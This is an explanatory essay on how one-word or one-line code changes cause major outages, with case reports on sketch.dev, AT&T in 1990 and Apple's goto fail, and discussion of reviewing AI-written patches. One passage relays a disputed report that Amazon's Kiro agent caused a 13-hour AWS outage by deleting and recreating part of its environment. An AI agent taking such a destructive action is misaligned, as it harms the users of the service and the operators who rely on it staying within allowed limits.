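# How small code changes cause large outages, and what this means for reviewing AI-written patches

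## How a code change reaches users, and what makes it look trivial

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of the company's outage reports from 2010 to 2017. Most of the outages began with a change that Google itself had made. New versions of programs set off 37% of them and new settings set off 31%, while hardware set off 2%. The figures are old, and they can't show how often a release fails because they don't include a count of successful releases, but they do explain why engineers check an edit so many times before it reaches users.

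Some outages have been caused by tiny changes, such as one word, a missing check or an altered setting. These changes are a problem for review because reviewers have limited time, and the obvious way to save time is to spend less of it on changes that look trivial. The problem matters more as language models write more of the code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Fortune (2026) that AI now generates between 70% and 90% of its code. Fortune also noted that a single bad release at a company like Amazon can affect millions of customers.

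### From an edit to a running service

Suppose an engineer wants to alter how a program treats inactive users. She works on a branch, a separate copy of the shared code, and when she has edited the file she records the result as a commit, a saved snapshot with a short description. Software then compares the old file with the new one and prints a diff: the lines that the change removes and adds, as a reviewer sees them. Here is a diff of three lines, cut down from an example in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* by Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026):

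```
     print("Warning.")
-    process_user(user)
+    process_user(user, False)
```

A minus sign marks the removed line, and a plus sign marks its replacement. The unchanged first line only shows where the edit is. The usual layout prints three unchanged lines around each edit by default, according to *Unified Format*, part of the manual for GNU's widely used diff program. Each continuous block of changed lines is a hunk, so a diff with edits in two distant parts of a file has two hunks.

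The added line passes a second value, `False`, to `process_user`. The effect of that value depends on how `process_user` is defined. The engineer did not change the definition, so the diff does not show it, and a reviewer has to open another file to read it.

A patch is the same change in a form that a program can apply to another copy of the code. Contributors to projects such as the Linux kernel used to post patches to a mailing list, where volunteers read them and replied by email (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*). Today the engineer would more likely open a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the shared code once others have reviewed it. On the hosting site GitHub, the pull request contains her description, the discussion, the results of automated checks and the diff, and reviewers can comment on particular lines (GitHub, *About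 pull requests*).

The automated checks include a build, which tries to turn the code into a working program, and tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test catches a mistake only if it triggers the behaviour that the mistake changes. Once the change has the required approvals and passes the checks, the engineer merges it into the shared code. This routine spread after GitHub's launch in 2008, and Kamalı and colleagues report that reviews in that period generally took between a few hours and a day. They argue that AI assistants have since increased the amount of code awaiting review, while the process has kept largely the same structure.

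After a change is merged, the company still has to install the new version on its servers before users get it, and it can do so in stages. In a canary release, it gives the new version to a small share of servers or users first and watches for problems. It can also put the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns code on or off without installing a new version. Both methods aim to limit the blast radius, the share of users or systems that a failure can reach. Engineers monitor error rates and similar measurements during the release, and if these get worse, they can do a rollback, which returns the system to the previous version. A rollback does not by itself restore data that the faulty version damaged or deleted.

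### How a coding agent makes an edit

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools over many steps. The model produces only text. Ordinary software called the scaffold turns that text into actions, such as opening a file or running the tests, and passes back the results. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding agents and found that their editing methods had converged. Five of them use exact string replacement, in which the model writes out the passage to remove and its replacement, and the scaffold swaps one for the other. Gemini CLI and Cline combine a similar tool with one that writes whole files. Only mini-swe-agent edits files through shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system accepts. In one mode of an agent named Agentless, the scaffold returns the same message after every edit, that the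 file is "successfully edited", but applies the edits later, so the model never sees the edited file.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer similar tools. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* lists four commands: view a file, replace a string, create a file, and insert text after a given line. With OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the model writes diffs that create, update or delete files, and separate software applies them. Neither tool has a cut or paste command. OpenAI advises developers to steer the model toward small, focused diffs.

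An AI coding tool may write out the text it is deleting, instead of giving an instruction such as "remove lines 200 to 300", partly because language models handle line numbers badly. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to express its edits in several formats. It solved 33% of tasks on average across their benchmarks when it wrote standard diffs, which locate each edit by line number, and 54% when the diffs quoted the surrounding text instead. Rewriting the complete code raised the average to 57%, but it costs more and, they warn, risks more unrequested changes. A reply in the thread *Why does the Agent need to write the code it removes*, on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gives a more practical reason: an earlier edit in the same run may have shifted the lines since the model read the file.

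This way of editing matters most when code moves from one place to another. Moving code is a common form of refactoring, which means restructuring code in a way intended to keep its behaviour the same. A person moves an 80-line function by cutting and pasting it, which keeps the characters the same. An agent limited to Anthropic's four commands has to write the 80 lines twice, once as the text to remove and once as the text to insert. The instructions for the tool require the first copy to match the file exactly, including spaces, and require an error message if it does not. They don't require the second copy to be checked against the first, so the edit goes through even if the model writes one word differently the second time.

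When a block of 80 lines moves between files, the diff shows 80 deleted lines in one file and 80 added lines in the other, whether the author pasted the block or retyped it. A reviewer who assumes it was pasted has little reason to compare the two copies word by word. The outage at sketch.dev began with one word changed during such a move.

It is less clear how often models make mistakes in such copying. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent and model consistently misunderstand concept of "moving" code/files*, a user complains that the agent wrote a new file with different content and then deleted the original, but this is one person's account. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which 11 open models had to copy lists of long decimal numbers into Python code. With 100 numbers, about 41% of the runs were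 perfect, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, made no mistakes. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect.

Those rates do not apply to moved code. Random digits are harder to copy than program text, where grammar and meaning narrow down the next word. Some of the failures also look as if the model stopped early, which a reviewer or a build would probably notice. The test also included none of the leading commercial models. The effect of length does apply to moved code. If a model copies each line correctly with probability *q*, and errors are independent, it copies *N* lines without an error with probability *q* to the power *N*. A model that gets 999 lines in 1,000 right would complete a 300-line move without an error about 74% of the time. Haque and colleagues found that accuracy per item fell as the lists grew, so the models they tested did worse than this formula predicts.

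Some agents avoid the problem for some edits. An agent with access to a shell can move a whole file with one command. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also calls the code editor's own functions for renaming things and moving files. In an example from Kiro's *Refactoring made right*, renaming one function requires updating eight references and three imports across four files, and the editor finds them all from the structure of the code. This is a company's description of its own product, but programmers have long used the same editor functions themselves. Kiro's method covers renaming and moving files, and the company lists extracting a block of code into a new function as a possible later addition.

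### Defects and their triggers

A mistake in the code can exist for years before an event makes it harmful. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. A fault is the underlying flaw, an error is the wrong internal state that results from it, and a failure is the point at which users get bad service or none. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise, according to lecture slides from HPI (2014), a German computing institute. A dormant fault in production software is also called a latent defect, and it does no harm until particular conditions arise. The event, input or load that creates those conditions, and so causes the failure, is the trigger.

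Engineers separate the root cause from the trigger when they write a post-incident report, an organisation's published account of an outage, its causes and its remedies. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a model for such reports, describes an invented outage. A search service for Shakespeare's works fails to release a small system resource whenever somebody searches for a word that Shakespeare never used. Such searches are rare, so nobody notices the leak. Then a lost sonnet containing a new word turns up, traffic rises 88-fold, many people search for that word, and the servers run out of the resource and crash. The report lists the leak under "Root Causes" and the surge under "Trigger".

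Monitoring pages an engineer within a minute, but the outage lasts 66 minutes. A rollback would not help, because no release triggered the failure. The team adds servers and an updated index that contains the sonnet, then restores traffic in stages of 1%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 100%.

New program versions triggered 37% of the outages in Google's statistics, but a new version can set off a defect that was already there. Google tabulates root causes separately from triggers, with software at 41% and failures of the development process at 20%.

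### Three meanings of "trivial"

People who call a change trivial after an outage may mean different things. They may mean that the diff was small. A reviewer can read two lines in seconds, but what can go wrong is mostly in code that the diff does not show, as with `process_user` above.

A large diff can also look trivial because of its description, such as "moved code, no change in behaviour". The error may be a single wrong word among 300 moved lines, visible to the reviewer but surrounded by correct code.

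A trivial change can also be a small operational or configuration change, such as raising a limit, editing a setting or switching off a tool, that triggers an existing defect. The change may be reasonable, and the faulty code may have been in production for years. Sometimes there is no diff to review, and when there is one, a reviewer could check every line and find nothing wrong.

Each of these calls for a different safeguard, so later sections group the outages accordingly. The first group is outages caused by one wrong statement, with a note on whether the diff containing it was small or large. The second is outages in which a later change or event triggered a dormant defect.

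### AI-written and AI-assisted changes

An AI-written patch is a change whose code a language model wrote, whether or not a person reviewed it. An AI-assisted change is, more broadly, any change in which an AI tool played a part, including by advising a person who then wrote the code or ran the command.

News reports often fail to separate outages caused by AI-written code from outages that involve AI in other ways. Tech Brew (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the AI agent Kiro had caused several AWS outages, including a 13-hour outage in December 2025 that followed the agent's deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon disputed this and blamed human error. If the report is right, the agent carried out an operational action, and reviewing patches more closely might not have prevented the outage. Tech Brew also wrote that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign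 off on "AI-assisted changes" from junior developers, which a spokesperson also disputed. A count of incidents involving "AI-assisted changes" would include cases in which a person wrote every line, so it could not measure the quality of the code that models write.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish why a one-word edit can change everything a program does, but not how often that happens. A case report documents at least one real instance, usually with the faulty line and a timeline to the minute. But the organisation at fault normally investigates itself and chooses what to publish, and nobody writes reports on the thousands of similar changes that did no harm.

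Repository studies use the stored history of many projects to measure what share of changes later needed a fix and to look for what those changes had in common. The same records can be used to build a risk score, which is a model's estimate, made before release, of how likely a change is to cause an incident. The weakness of these studies is that teams don't assign changes at random. If AI agents get the easier jobs, AI-written patches may have a lower rate of bugs because the jobs were easier, not because the agents write better code. Surveys record what engineers believe and remember, so they are useful for studying review habits but much less reliable for measuring how many outages AI caused.

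Only an experiment can hold the change fixed and vary one thing at a time. For instance, researchers can plant an error in a diff and give the same diff to two groups of reviewers who work under different rules. Experiments can also measure how many planted bugs are found by catching tests, which are generated for a particular change and meant to fail if that change introduces a bug. However, experiments are less realistic than actual reviews because participants know that nothing will break if they miss the error. Results for one year's models also may not hold for the next year's.

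## Why the size of an edit does not limit its effect

Changing a single bit of a program, one stored 0 or 1, can have drastic consequences. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in a talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, that computing has "no meaningful metric in which 'small' changes and 'small' effects go hand in hand". People expect a small change to have a small effect because most of the tools they grew up with work that way. In Dijkstra's examples, somebody who presses a little harder on a pencil gets a slightly thicker line, and a violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune.

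### One character, one bit

Here is an invented edit to a program that deletes old files:

```
-    if days_since_opened > 90:
+    if days_since_opened < 90:
         delete(file)
```

Suppose a cleanup script deletes files when `days_since_opened > 90`. Changing `>` to `<` makes it delete recently opened files and keep the abandoned ones. Changing 90 to 91 also replaces one character, but it only keeps some files for an extra day. Renaming `days_since_opened` throughout a large program could alter hundreds of lines without changing what the program does.

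In *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, Dijkstra (1992) sketched a proof that some single-bit changes must have large effects if memory is to be used efficiently. If each pattern of *n* bits represents a value, and flipping one bit never changes that value by more than 1, then no two values can be more than *n* apart, because flipping at most *n* bits turns any pattern into any other. Eight bits could then represent only the whole numbers from 0 to 8. Ordinary binary notation uses eight bits to represent the numbers from 0 to 255, but flipping the first bit changes the number by 128. Representing the same range without such jumps would take 255 bits.

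The proof relies on a "meaningful" measure of the distance between two values. Counting the bits that differ would make every one-bit change small by definition, but it would also make 0 and 128 neighbours, even though the difference matters to a customer whose bank balance changes from one to the other. Computers store programs as bits too, so the argument applies to instructions as well as numbers.

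*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) makes a related argument about inputs rather than edits. Parnas had just resigned from a panel advising on the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme, whose software he thought nobody could make trustworthy. He wrote that continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so a small change in input always causes a small change in output. Computer hardware isn't continuous, but it consists of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of possible states and little such repetition.

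Passing tests at two values does not show that a program works for the values between them. A program that handles 89 and 91 days correctly may still fail at 90, unlike a hammer, which will work on every nail in a box if it works on the smallest and the largest.

### Comparing two versions by machine

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, and no tool can compare the old and new versions of every program and report whether they behave alike. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide which programs have it. Giving the same answers as last week's version is a property of this kind, whereas containing the word `if`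 is a property of the text, which a tool can easily check.

A one-line diff is enough to show the difficulty:

```
 def square(n):
+    mystery()
     return n * n
```

Suppose that `mystery` is a function elsewhere in the program that performs a calculation and affects nothing else. The new version returns the same squares as the old one if the calculation finishes, and never returns anything if it runs forever. A tool that could always determine whether the two versions behave alike could also determine whether `mystery` ever finishes, whatever calculation it contained. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this, so the comparison tool can't exist. The diff here is a single line, so keeping diffs small does not avoid the problem.

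These proofs assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a tool could check them all, but *n* bits of memory have 2 to the power *n* possible states, which is far too many to check in practice.

Rice added that there would be "special methods for particular functions", and engineers have built many. One is regression verification, which tries to prove that a program is equivalent to its previous version. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) explains how to turn this into an ordinary verification task. An engineer writes a short program that calls both versions with the same input and asserts that the results are equal, and a standard tool then tries to prove the assertion for every input. The old version serves as the specification, so she does not have to write one. Researchers believe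 the proof is usually easier when the two versions are closely related.

Such tools check something narrower than full equivalence. A bounded checker examines every run up to some limit, such as ten passes through a loop, so it misses a difference that first appears on the eleventh. Other tools prove only that the two versions give the same result whenever both finish. *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) discusses this property, called partial equivalence, along with other forms of equivalence. By that standard, the `mystery` edit counts as harmless even if the new version hangs forever, which would be an outage in a running service.

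Scale is the other obstacle. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes that formal methods give stronger guarantees than tests but often cannot handle large programs. Language models may help write the proofs. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, a 2026 paper on regression verification, a model infers contracts, which state what a piece of code requires and guarantees. A language model can also judge whether two patches are equivalent, but its judgement is not a proof. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models from late 2025 compared AI-written patches with known correct ones, and many of the comparisons required reading code outside the patch. When the models answered in a single step, given the relevant tests, they were right 80% to 87% of the time.

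Differential fuzzing runs both versions of a program on many generated inputs and compares the results. Any mismatch proves that the behaviour changed. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) tested refactorings by six language models this way. Qwen 2.5, Olmo 3 and GPT-4o, all well behind today's best models, changed the program's behaviour in 19% to 22% of cases, despite instructions to avoid unsafe rewriting. The true share could be higher, since fuzzing can miss differences that appear only on inputs it didn't try.

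### How a faulty line passes its tests

Most teams rely on tests, but a test can run a faulty line and still pass. Testing researchers explain this with a model called reach, infect, propagate. To catch the fault, a test has to reach the faulty line, the line has to infect the program's state by producing a wrong value, and that value has to propagate to a result that somebody can see. Avižienis and colleagues call the faulty line a fault, the wrong value an error, and the visible wrong result a failure.

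Suppose a shop charges 5 dollars for shipping but nothing on orders of 50 dollars or more, and an edit changes one character:

```
 def shipping_fee(price, quantity):
     if quantity == 0:
         return 0
-    total = price * quantity
+    total = price + quantity
     if total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5
```

Five tests give these results:

| Price | Quantity | Correct total | Faulty total | Correct fee | Faulty fee | Test |
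|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | not computed | not computed | 0 | 0 | passes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | passes |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 13 | 5 | 5 | passes |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 61 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 30 | 0 | 5 | fails |

The test with a quantity of 0 never reaches the faulty line. With inputs of 2 and 2, the line runs but happens to give the right total. With 3 and 10, or 60 and 1, the total is wrong but falls on the same side of 50 as the right total, so the fee is still correct. Together, these four tests run every line of the function, so its code coverage, the share of lines that tests run, is 100%. Only the order of ten items at 20 dollars exposes the mistake, and only if the test checks the fee rather than just checking that the function returns a number.

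The chance of a visible failure is the product of the chances at each step. If 1 request in 100 reaches a faulty line, 1 in 10 of those produces a wrong value, and 1 in 10 of the wrong values alters the result, then 1 request in 10,000 fails. A hundred tests drawn at random from such requests would have about a 1% chance of finding the fault, but in a service that handles a million requests a day, about 100 would fail each day.

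### How a small fault grows

The simplest way a small fault can do great damage is by repeating. Weinberg (2015), in *The Universal Pattern of Huge Software Losses*, describes several cases from his consulting work and the press. At one national bank, a programmer lengthened the serial number on loan documents by two digits. The longer number overwrote the end of the next field, so an interest rate of 7.3845% became 7.3800%. Weinberg puts the loss at more than $1 billion, which seems high, since that difference on $500 billion of loans is $22.5 million a year. He doesn't name the bank, so nobody can check the figure. More usefully, he points out that "trivial" describes how hard a change is to make, not what happens if it is wrong.

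A fault in a shared dependency can spread to every service that uses it. If 50 services use the same login system, an edit that breaks logins breaks all 50, including those whose own code hasn't changed for months.

Instant global replication removes the protection of a gradual release. A company may install a new program version on a few servers at a time but keep settings and access rules in a database that copies every new value to all its data centres within seconds. This speed is useful when the new value blocks an attack, but if the value is wrong or triggers a latent defect in the program that reads it, every region can fail before an engineer sees the first alert.

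Programs commonly retry failed requests because many failures last only a moment, but retries multiply when services call one another. Suppose a request passes through three services in a row on its way to a database, and each service tries a failing call up to three times. If the database stops responding, one user's click can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. Changing the limit from 3 to 4 in all three services raises the number to 64.

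Extra work is most dangerous when servers have little capacity to spare. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 800. If two fail, the other eight run at full capacity. If a third fails, the remaining seven each receive about 114 requests a second, and unanswered requests pile up across the group at 100 a second. If the overload crashes another server, the last six each receive about 133. A fault that stopped three of the ten servers can therefore stop them all. Engineers call this a cascade, and a later section describes a Microsoft 365 outage that involved one.

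### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The service may not recover even after the three servers come back. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name metastable failure to an outage in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the trigger has gone.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another task cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests now fail, their senders retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and being retried. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker (2021) describes a related failure from his experience as an engineer at AWS. Servers may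 be answering requests at full speed after the senders have stopped waiting, so none of the work is useful.

A cache, which stores recent answers, can put a system in the same danger. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second and a cache handles 90% of requests before they reach the database, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that rate, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. A one-character edit could cause this by changing the names under which the program looks up stored answers, because every lookup would then miss.

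Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Around 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty releases of code or settings, or latent bugs. Retries kept more than half of the outages going, and in more than half, engineers had to reduce the load, for example by turning requests away. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. However, organisations mainly publish reports on severe outages, and these often lacked detail, so the researchers sometimes had to judge for themselves whether a failure was metastable.

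Bronson and colleagues consider the feedback loop, not the trigger, to be the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. Brooker agrees and warns that ordinary measurements can lead engineers to strengthen the loop. Adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so the edit looks like an improvement until a brief fault turns into a retry storm.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom. They simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, with a retry for any request still unanswered after four steps. The system recovered from a mild surge, but after a more severe one the backlog grew without limit, even though new requests had fallen back to 30. The server was spending its capacity on retries of requests it had already answered. Two fixes, either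 of which could be a small edit, eliminated the failure. One made retries progressively less frequent. The other served original requests before retries, and it worked better because it avoided the added delay.

### Why most small edits do no harm

None of this theory shows how often small changes cause disasters, and Dijkstra's proof shows only that some one-bit changes have large effects. In his eight-bit memory, four of the eight possible bit flips change the number by 8 or less. Many one-character mistakes in code, such as a missing bracket, stop the build and never reach users. Many other small edits correct a comment or the wording of a message.

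Cloud systems also have defences against faults that reach production. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) observes that mechanisms such as timeouts and retries prevent or soften the vast majority of failures in these systems. Retries can prolong an overload, but they also hide thousands of momentary faults from users. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported outages.

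Small diffs are also easier to review and test, because there are fewer lines to read, fewer combinations of changes to consider and fewer altered behaviours to cover. Splitting a 500-line change into ten diffs doesn't remove any mistakes by itself, but it makes a failure easier to trace. If a release containing a single change fails, engineers know what to undo. If it contains 50 changes and the cause is unknown, they can find the faulty one by repeatedly halving the set of candidates, which takes up to six rounds of testing.

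## Case reports of a single wrong statement

On 15 July 2025, a one-word change took down sketch.dev, a service run by a company that makes a coding agent. A language model was refactoring the service's code and changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving a block from one file to another. Bruce Schneier's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) reports that this turned code meant to log an error into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. The company's engineers gave a fuller account on their blog.

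### The sketch.dev outage

The moved block had one loop inside another. The outer loop went through a list of installations, the places where the software had been set up, and the inner loop made requests about one installation at a time. In simplified form, with invented names, the original worked like this:

```
for installation in installations:
    while True:
        page, error = fetch_next_page(installation)
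        if error:
            # continue with other installations
            log(error)
            break
        save(page)
        if page.is_last:
            break
```

A `break` ends the innermost loop around it, and a `continue` skips to that loop's next pass. When a request failed, `break` ended the inner loop, which let the outer loop move on to the next installation. The comment's words "continue with other installations" were true of the outer loop, but the comment was inside the inner loop, where a `continue` instruction would skip to the inner loop's next pass.

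In the same simplified form, the file that lost the block showed these lines:

```
-        if error:
-            # continue with other installations
-            log(error)
-            break
```

The file that gained it showed these:

```
+        if error:
+            # continue with other installations
+            log(error)
+            continue
```

The `continue` statement returned the program to the top of the inner loop, where it sent the failing request again for the same installation. If the request kept failing, the program never reached the other installations. A reviewer who compared the new line with the comment above it would have found that they matched.

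Suppose each failing call takes 100 milliseconds. The original code makes one such call, logs the error and moves on. The new code makes 10 calls a second with no pause between them, or 36,000 an hour, and every request that hits the same error starts another loop. A call that fails faster does more damage, because at 1 millisecond per call a single loop makes 3.6 million calls an hour.

The engineers first blamed database queries. They found the loop after noticing that the trouble coincided with the CEO's login. That fits the mechanism, since the faulty line runs only when a request fails, so the new version could have been harmless to a user whose requests all succeeded. The engineers reverted the change.

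The error was part of a larger refactoring that was not supposed to change the code's behaviour. A commenter on Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review to confirm that it didn't. A test in which one installation always returns an error would have exposed the loop. Some review tools also mark moved lines, which makes an altered line easier to notice. Later sections discuss such tests and tools.

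### Why the word changed, and the clipboard remedy

The engineers explained the slip as a transcription error. Their agent had no way to cut and paste, so the model had retyped the block. In their account, two influences compete as a language model writes each piece of text: the passage it is supposed to copy, and local prediction, meaning whatever usually follows the words just written. The two nearly always agree because most code is fairly predictable, but they may differ inside a loop, just after a comment that begins with "continue".

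This explanation comes from the engineers and has not been tested. Somebody could easily test it by having the same model move the same block a thousand times with the original comment and a thousand times with the comment reworded as "go on to the next installation", then counting how often `break` is preserved in each case. If the rate didn't change, the comment would be an unlikely cause, though the error could still come from the copying itself. The copying test by Haque and colleagues did not examine whether a nearby word can cause a copying error.

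The remedy doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The engineers gave their agent a clipboard, which lets the model select a passage and have ordinary software move it unchanged, even if the comments around it are misleading. This protects only edits in which the model uses the clipboard. A model that has to adapt a block to its new surroundings will still rewrite some of the code.

The same code can also behave differently after it is moved. If an engineer pastes a block ending in `break` into a new inner loop, the `break` ends that loop instead of the one it used to end. A word-for-word comparison of the two copies would show no difference.

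### AT&T, January 1990

Programmers misjudged what a `break` statement would end long before language models wrote code. On 15 January 1990, about half of the long-distance, international and toll-free calls dialled on AT&T's American network did not go through, according to *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, a *New York Times* report (Sims, 1990). The network ran on 114 large computerised switches. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper written from press accounts and books, notes that AT&T had designed the network so that no single switch could bring it down.

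Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave the best account of the mechanism to the trade magazine *Telephony*, and *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* (Neumann, 1990) reproduces it. In mid-December, AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 switches so that they would react faster when a neighbour recovered from a fault. Under the old program, a recovered switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. The new program treated the first call from the recovered switch as the announcement, and the switch receiving it updated its records.

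On the afternoon of 15 January, a piece of equipment attached to the New York switch developed a fault. The switch signalled its neighbours to stop sending calls, spent four to six seconds resetting the equipment, and resumed service. A neighbouring switch received the first call from New York and began to update its records, but a second call message arrived before it had finished. The second message caused the program to wrongly register a fault in the switch's own signalling processor, and the switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.

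The neighbour's shutdown spread the problem. The neighbour announced that it was out of service, reset itself, and started sending calls again, just as the New York switch had done a few seconds earlier. Any switch connected to it that received two call messages too close together did the same. Seese said that nothing would have happened if the messages had been further apart.

"Too close" meant within a hundredth of a second, according to btw.media's summary of AT&T's technical statement. Each switch had a spare signalling processor to take over if the first failed, but the spare ran the same program and could receive the same pair of messages, so both could fail in turn. AT&T also reported that traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday.

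The New York fault was over within seconds, but the outage lasted about nine hours. The outage resembles the metastable failures that Bronson and colleagues later described, and the remedy was similar too. AT&T's engineers reduced the number of messages reaching the processors by suspending signalling traffic on backup links, and the network settled at 11:30 that evening. They restored the previous program the next day and later reproduced the fault in a laboratory.

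Burke's paper gives the faulty code in outline. Shortened further, it is:

```
switch (message) {
  case incoming_message:
    if (sender is marked out of service) {
      if (write buffer is empty)
        mark sender as in service
      else
        break
    }
    process message and set up pointers
    break
}
do optional parameter work
```

In the programming language C, a `switch` statement picks one of several cases to run, and a `break` inside it ends the whole `switch`, even if the `break` is also inside an `if`. The programmer apparently meant the first `break` to leave only the `if`, so that the program would go on to process the message. Instead, when a second message arrived while the buffer still held the first, the program skipped the processing step and jumped to the last line. That line used pointers (stored addresses of data) that the skipped step should have set, so it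 wrote over other data, and the telephone switch's error checks shut the processor down.

The faulty line in this listing is much less well documented than the chain reaction it started. Seese and AT&T described the timing, the damaged data and the resets, but btw.media points out that AT&T never published the source code and that the story of the `break` comes from secondary accounts. One of the earliest is a message dated 19 January 1990, four days after the outage, which a programmer passed on to a newsgroup after deleting the forwarding headers. The accounts agree on the type of mistake but differ on the code. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note about a tool for measuring test coverage, cites an April 1990 report in the journal *Software Engineering Notes* and prints a similar outline, but it puts the `break` in the first branch of the `if`, whereas Burke puts it after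 the `else`.

Burke calls the defect a one-line bug, but it reached the switches as part of a larger update that changed how they handled recovery. Nobody outside the company knows how long the diff was. The bug did no harm for about a month, including the busy Christmas season, because it was triggered only when a switch recovered and two calls followed closely enough.

AT&T said it had tested the update rigorously. The TCAT note argues that no test can have taken the branch with the `break`, and that covering every branch would very likely have revealed the mistake if the testers looked at the output. But a test had to deliver a second message while the switch was still handling the first to take that branch, and that timing is hard to arrange if nobody has thought of it.

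Programmers argued at the time about whether to blame the language. One reply to the forwarded message, *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested* (Leonard, 1990), objects that no compiler can read a programmer's mind, and that people should ask how well AT&T had tested and reviewed the program. Clifford Johnson argued similarly in *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (RISKS Digest, 1990) that all programmers make errors and a whole team is responsible for code this important, so the question is how the error got past everyone.

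Rob Warnock replied in the same issue by describing a feature of BLISS, an older language. A programmer could name a block and write `LEAVE` followed by that name, and the instruction would still leave the same block if somebody later added or removed a level of nesting. Several current languages have a similar feature. In the sketch.dev code, an instruction to continue the loop named `installations` would have done what the comment described, and a reviewer could have checked it without working out which loop was innermost. Steven Bellovin, also writing in that issue, doubted that anyone had shown that safer languages lower the error rate in real programs over their lifetimes.

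### Apple's duplicated line

Apple's "goto fail" bug of 2014 let an attacker on the same network pose as a secure website. It caused no outage, and everything appeared to work normally.

When a phone opens a secure connection, the website's server sends a certificate that identifies it. In some versions of the procedure, the server then sends a temporary key, signed with a private key that only the certificate's owner should have. The phone has to check that signature, because otherwise anybody could copy a genuine certificate, which is public, and attach their own key.

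hongrich, a GitHub user, posted a diff of Apple's checking function between two releases of its published source code. With simpler, invented function names and some lines left out, the part that matters is:

```
     if ((err = add_key_to_hash()) != 0)
         goto fail;
+        goto fail;
     if ((err = finish_hash()) != 0)
         goto fail;
     err = check_signature();
 fail:
     return err;
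```

Each `if` runs one step of the check and stores the result in `err`, where 0 means success. If a step fails, `goto fail` jumps to the end of the function, which cleans up and returns `err`. Without braces, an `if` in C controls only the next statement, so the second `goto fail` runs every time, despite its indentation. The function therefore always jumped to the end before checking the signature. Because the last step it ran had succeeded, `err` was still 0, and the function reported the signature as valid.

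Outsiders can see the extra `goto fail` only as part of a larger set of changes between releases. Within this function, the diff removes six lines and adds seven. Five of the new lines drop an argument named `ctx` from a function call, one changes a blank line, and the other is the extra `goto fail`. In other functions of Apple's *sslKeyExchange.c*, many calls pass `ctx` in a version from before the bug but not in the later version, which the GitHub user ay posted. The later version also renames the field `selectedCipherSpec` to `selectedCipherSpecParams`. An Apple engineer may still have added the `goto fail` line in a separate commit with a very small diff.

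The duplicated line would have been easy to see in a diff. Seven unchanged lines separate it from the nearest other edit, so a diff with the usual three lines of context would show it in its own hunk, with two identical lines in a row. Bellovin wrote in *Goto Fail* (2014) that the sequence would "stick out like a sore thumb" to any programmer who looked at it. Yet Apple released iOS 6 with the bug in September 2012 and did not fix it until 21 February 2014, about 17 months later. The source code was public for much of that time. It is not known whether anyone at Apple reviewed the edit.

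How the line got there is also unknown. Wheeler (2014), in *The Apple goto fail vulnerability*, found no explanation from Apple and guessed that a merge went wrong, since software that combines two engineers' edits to a file can duplicate a line. Bellovin thought a copying slip was plausible, citing a 1971 paperback novel in which the printer had repeated a paragraph. He also considered sabotage, but thought this would have been a clumsy attempt. A 2003 attempt to plant a flaw in the Linux kernel was much harder to notice, because it used a single `=` where a reader would expect `==`.

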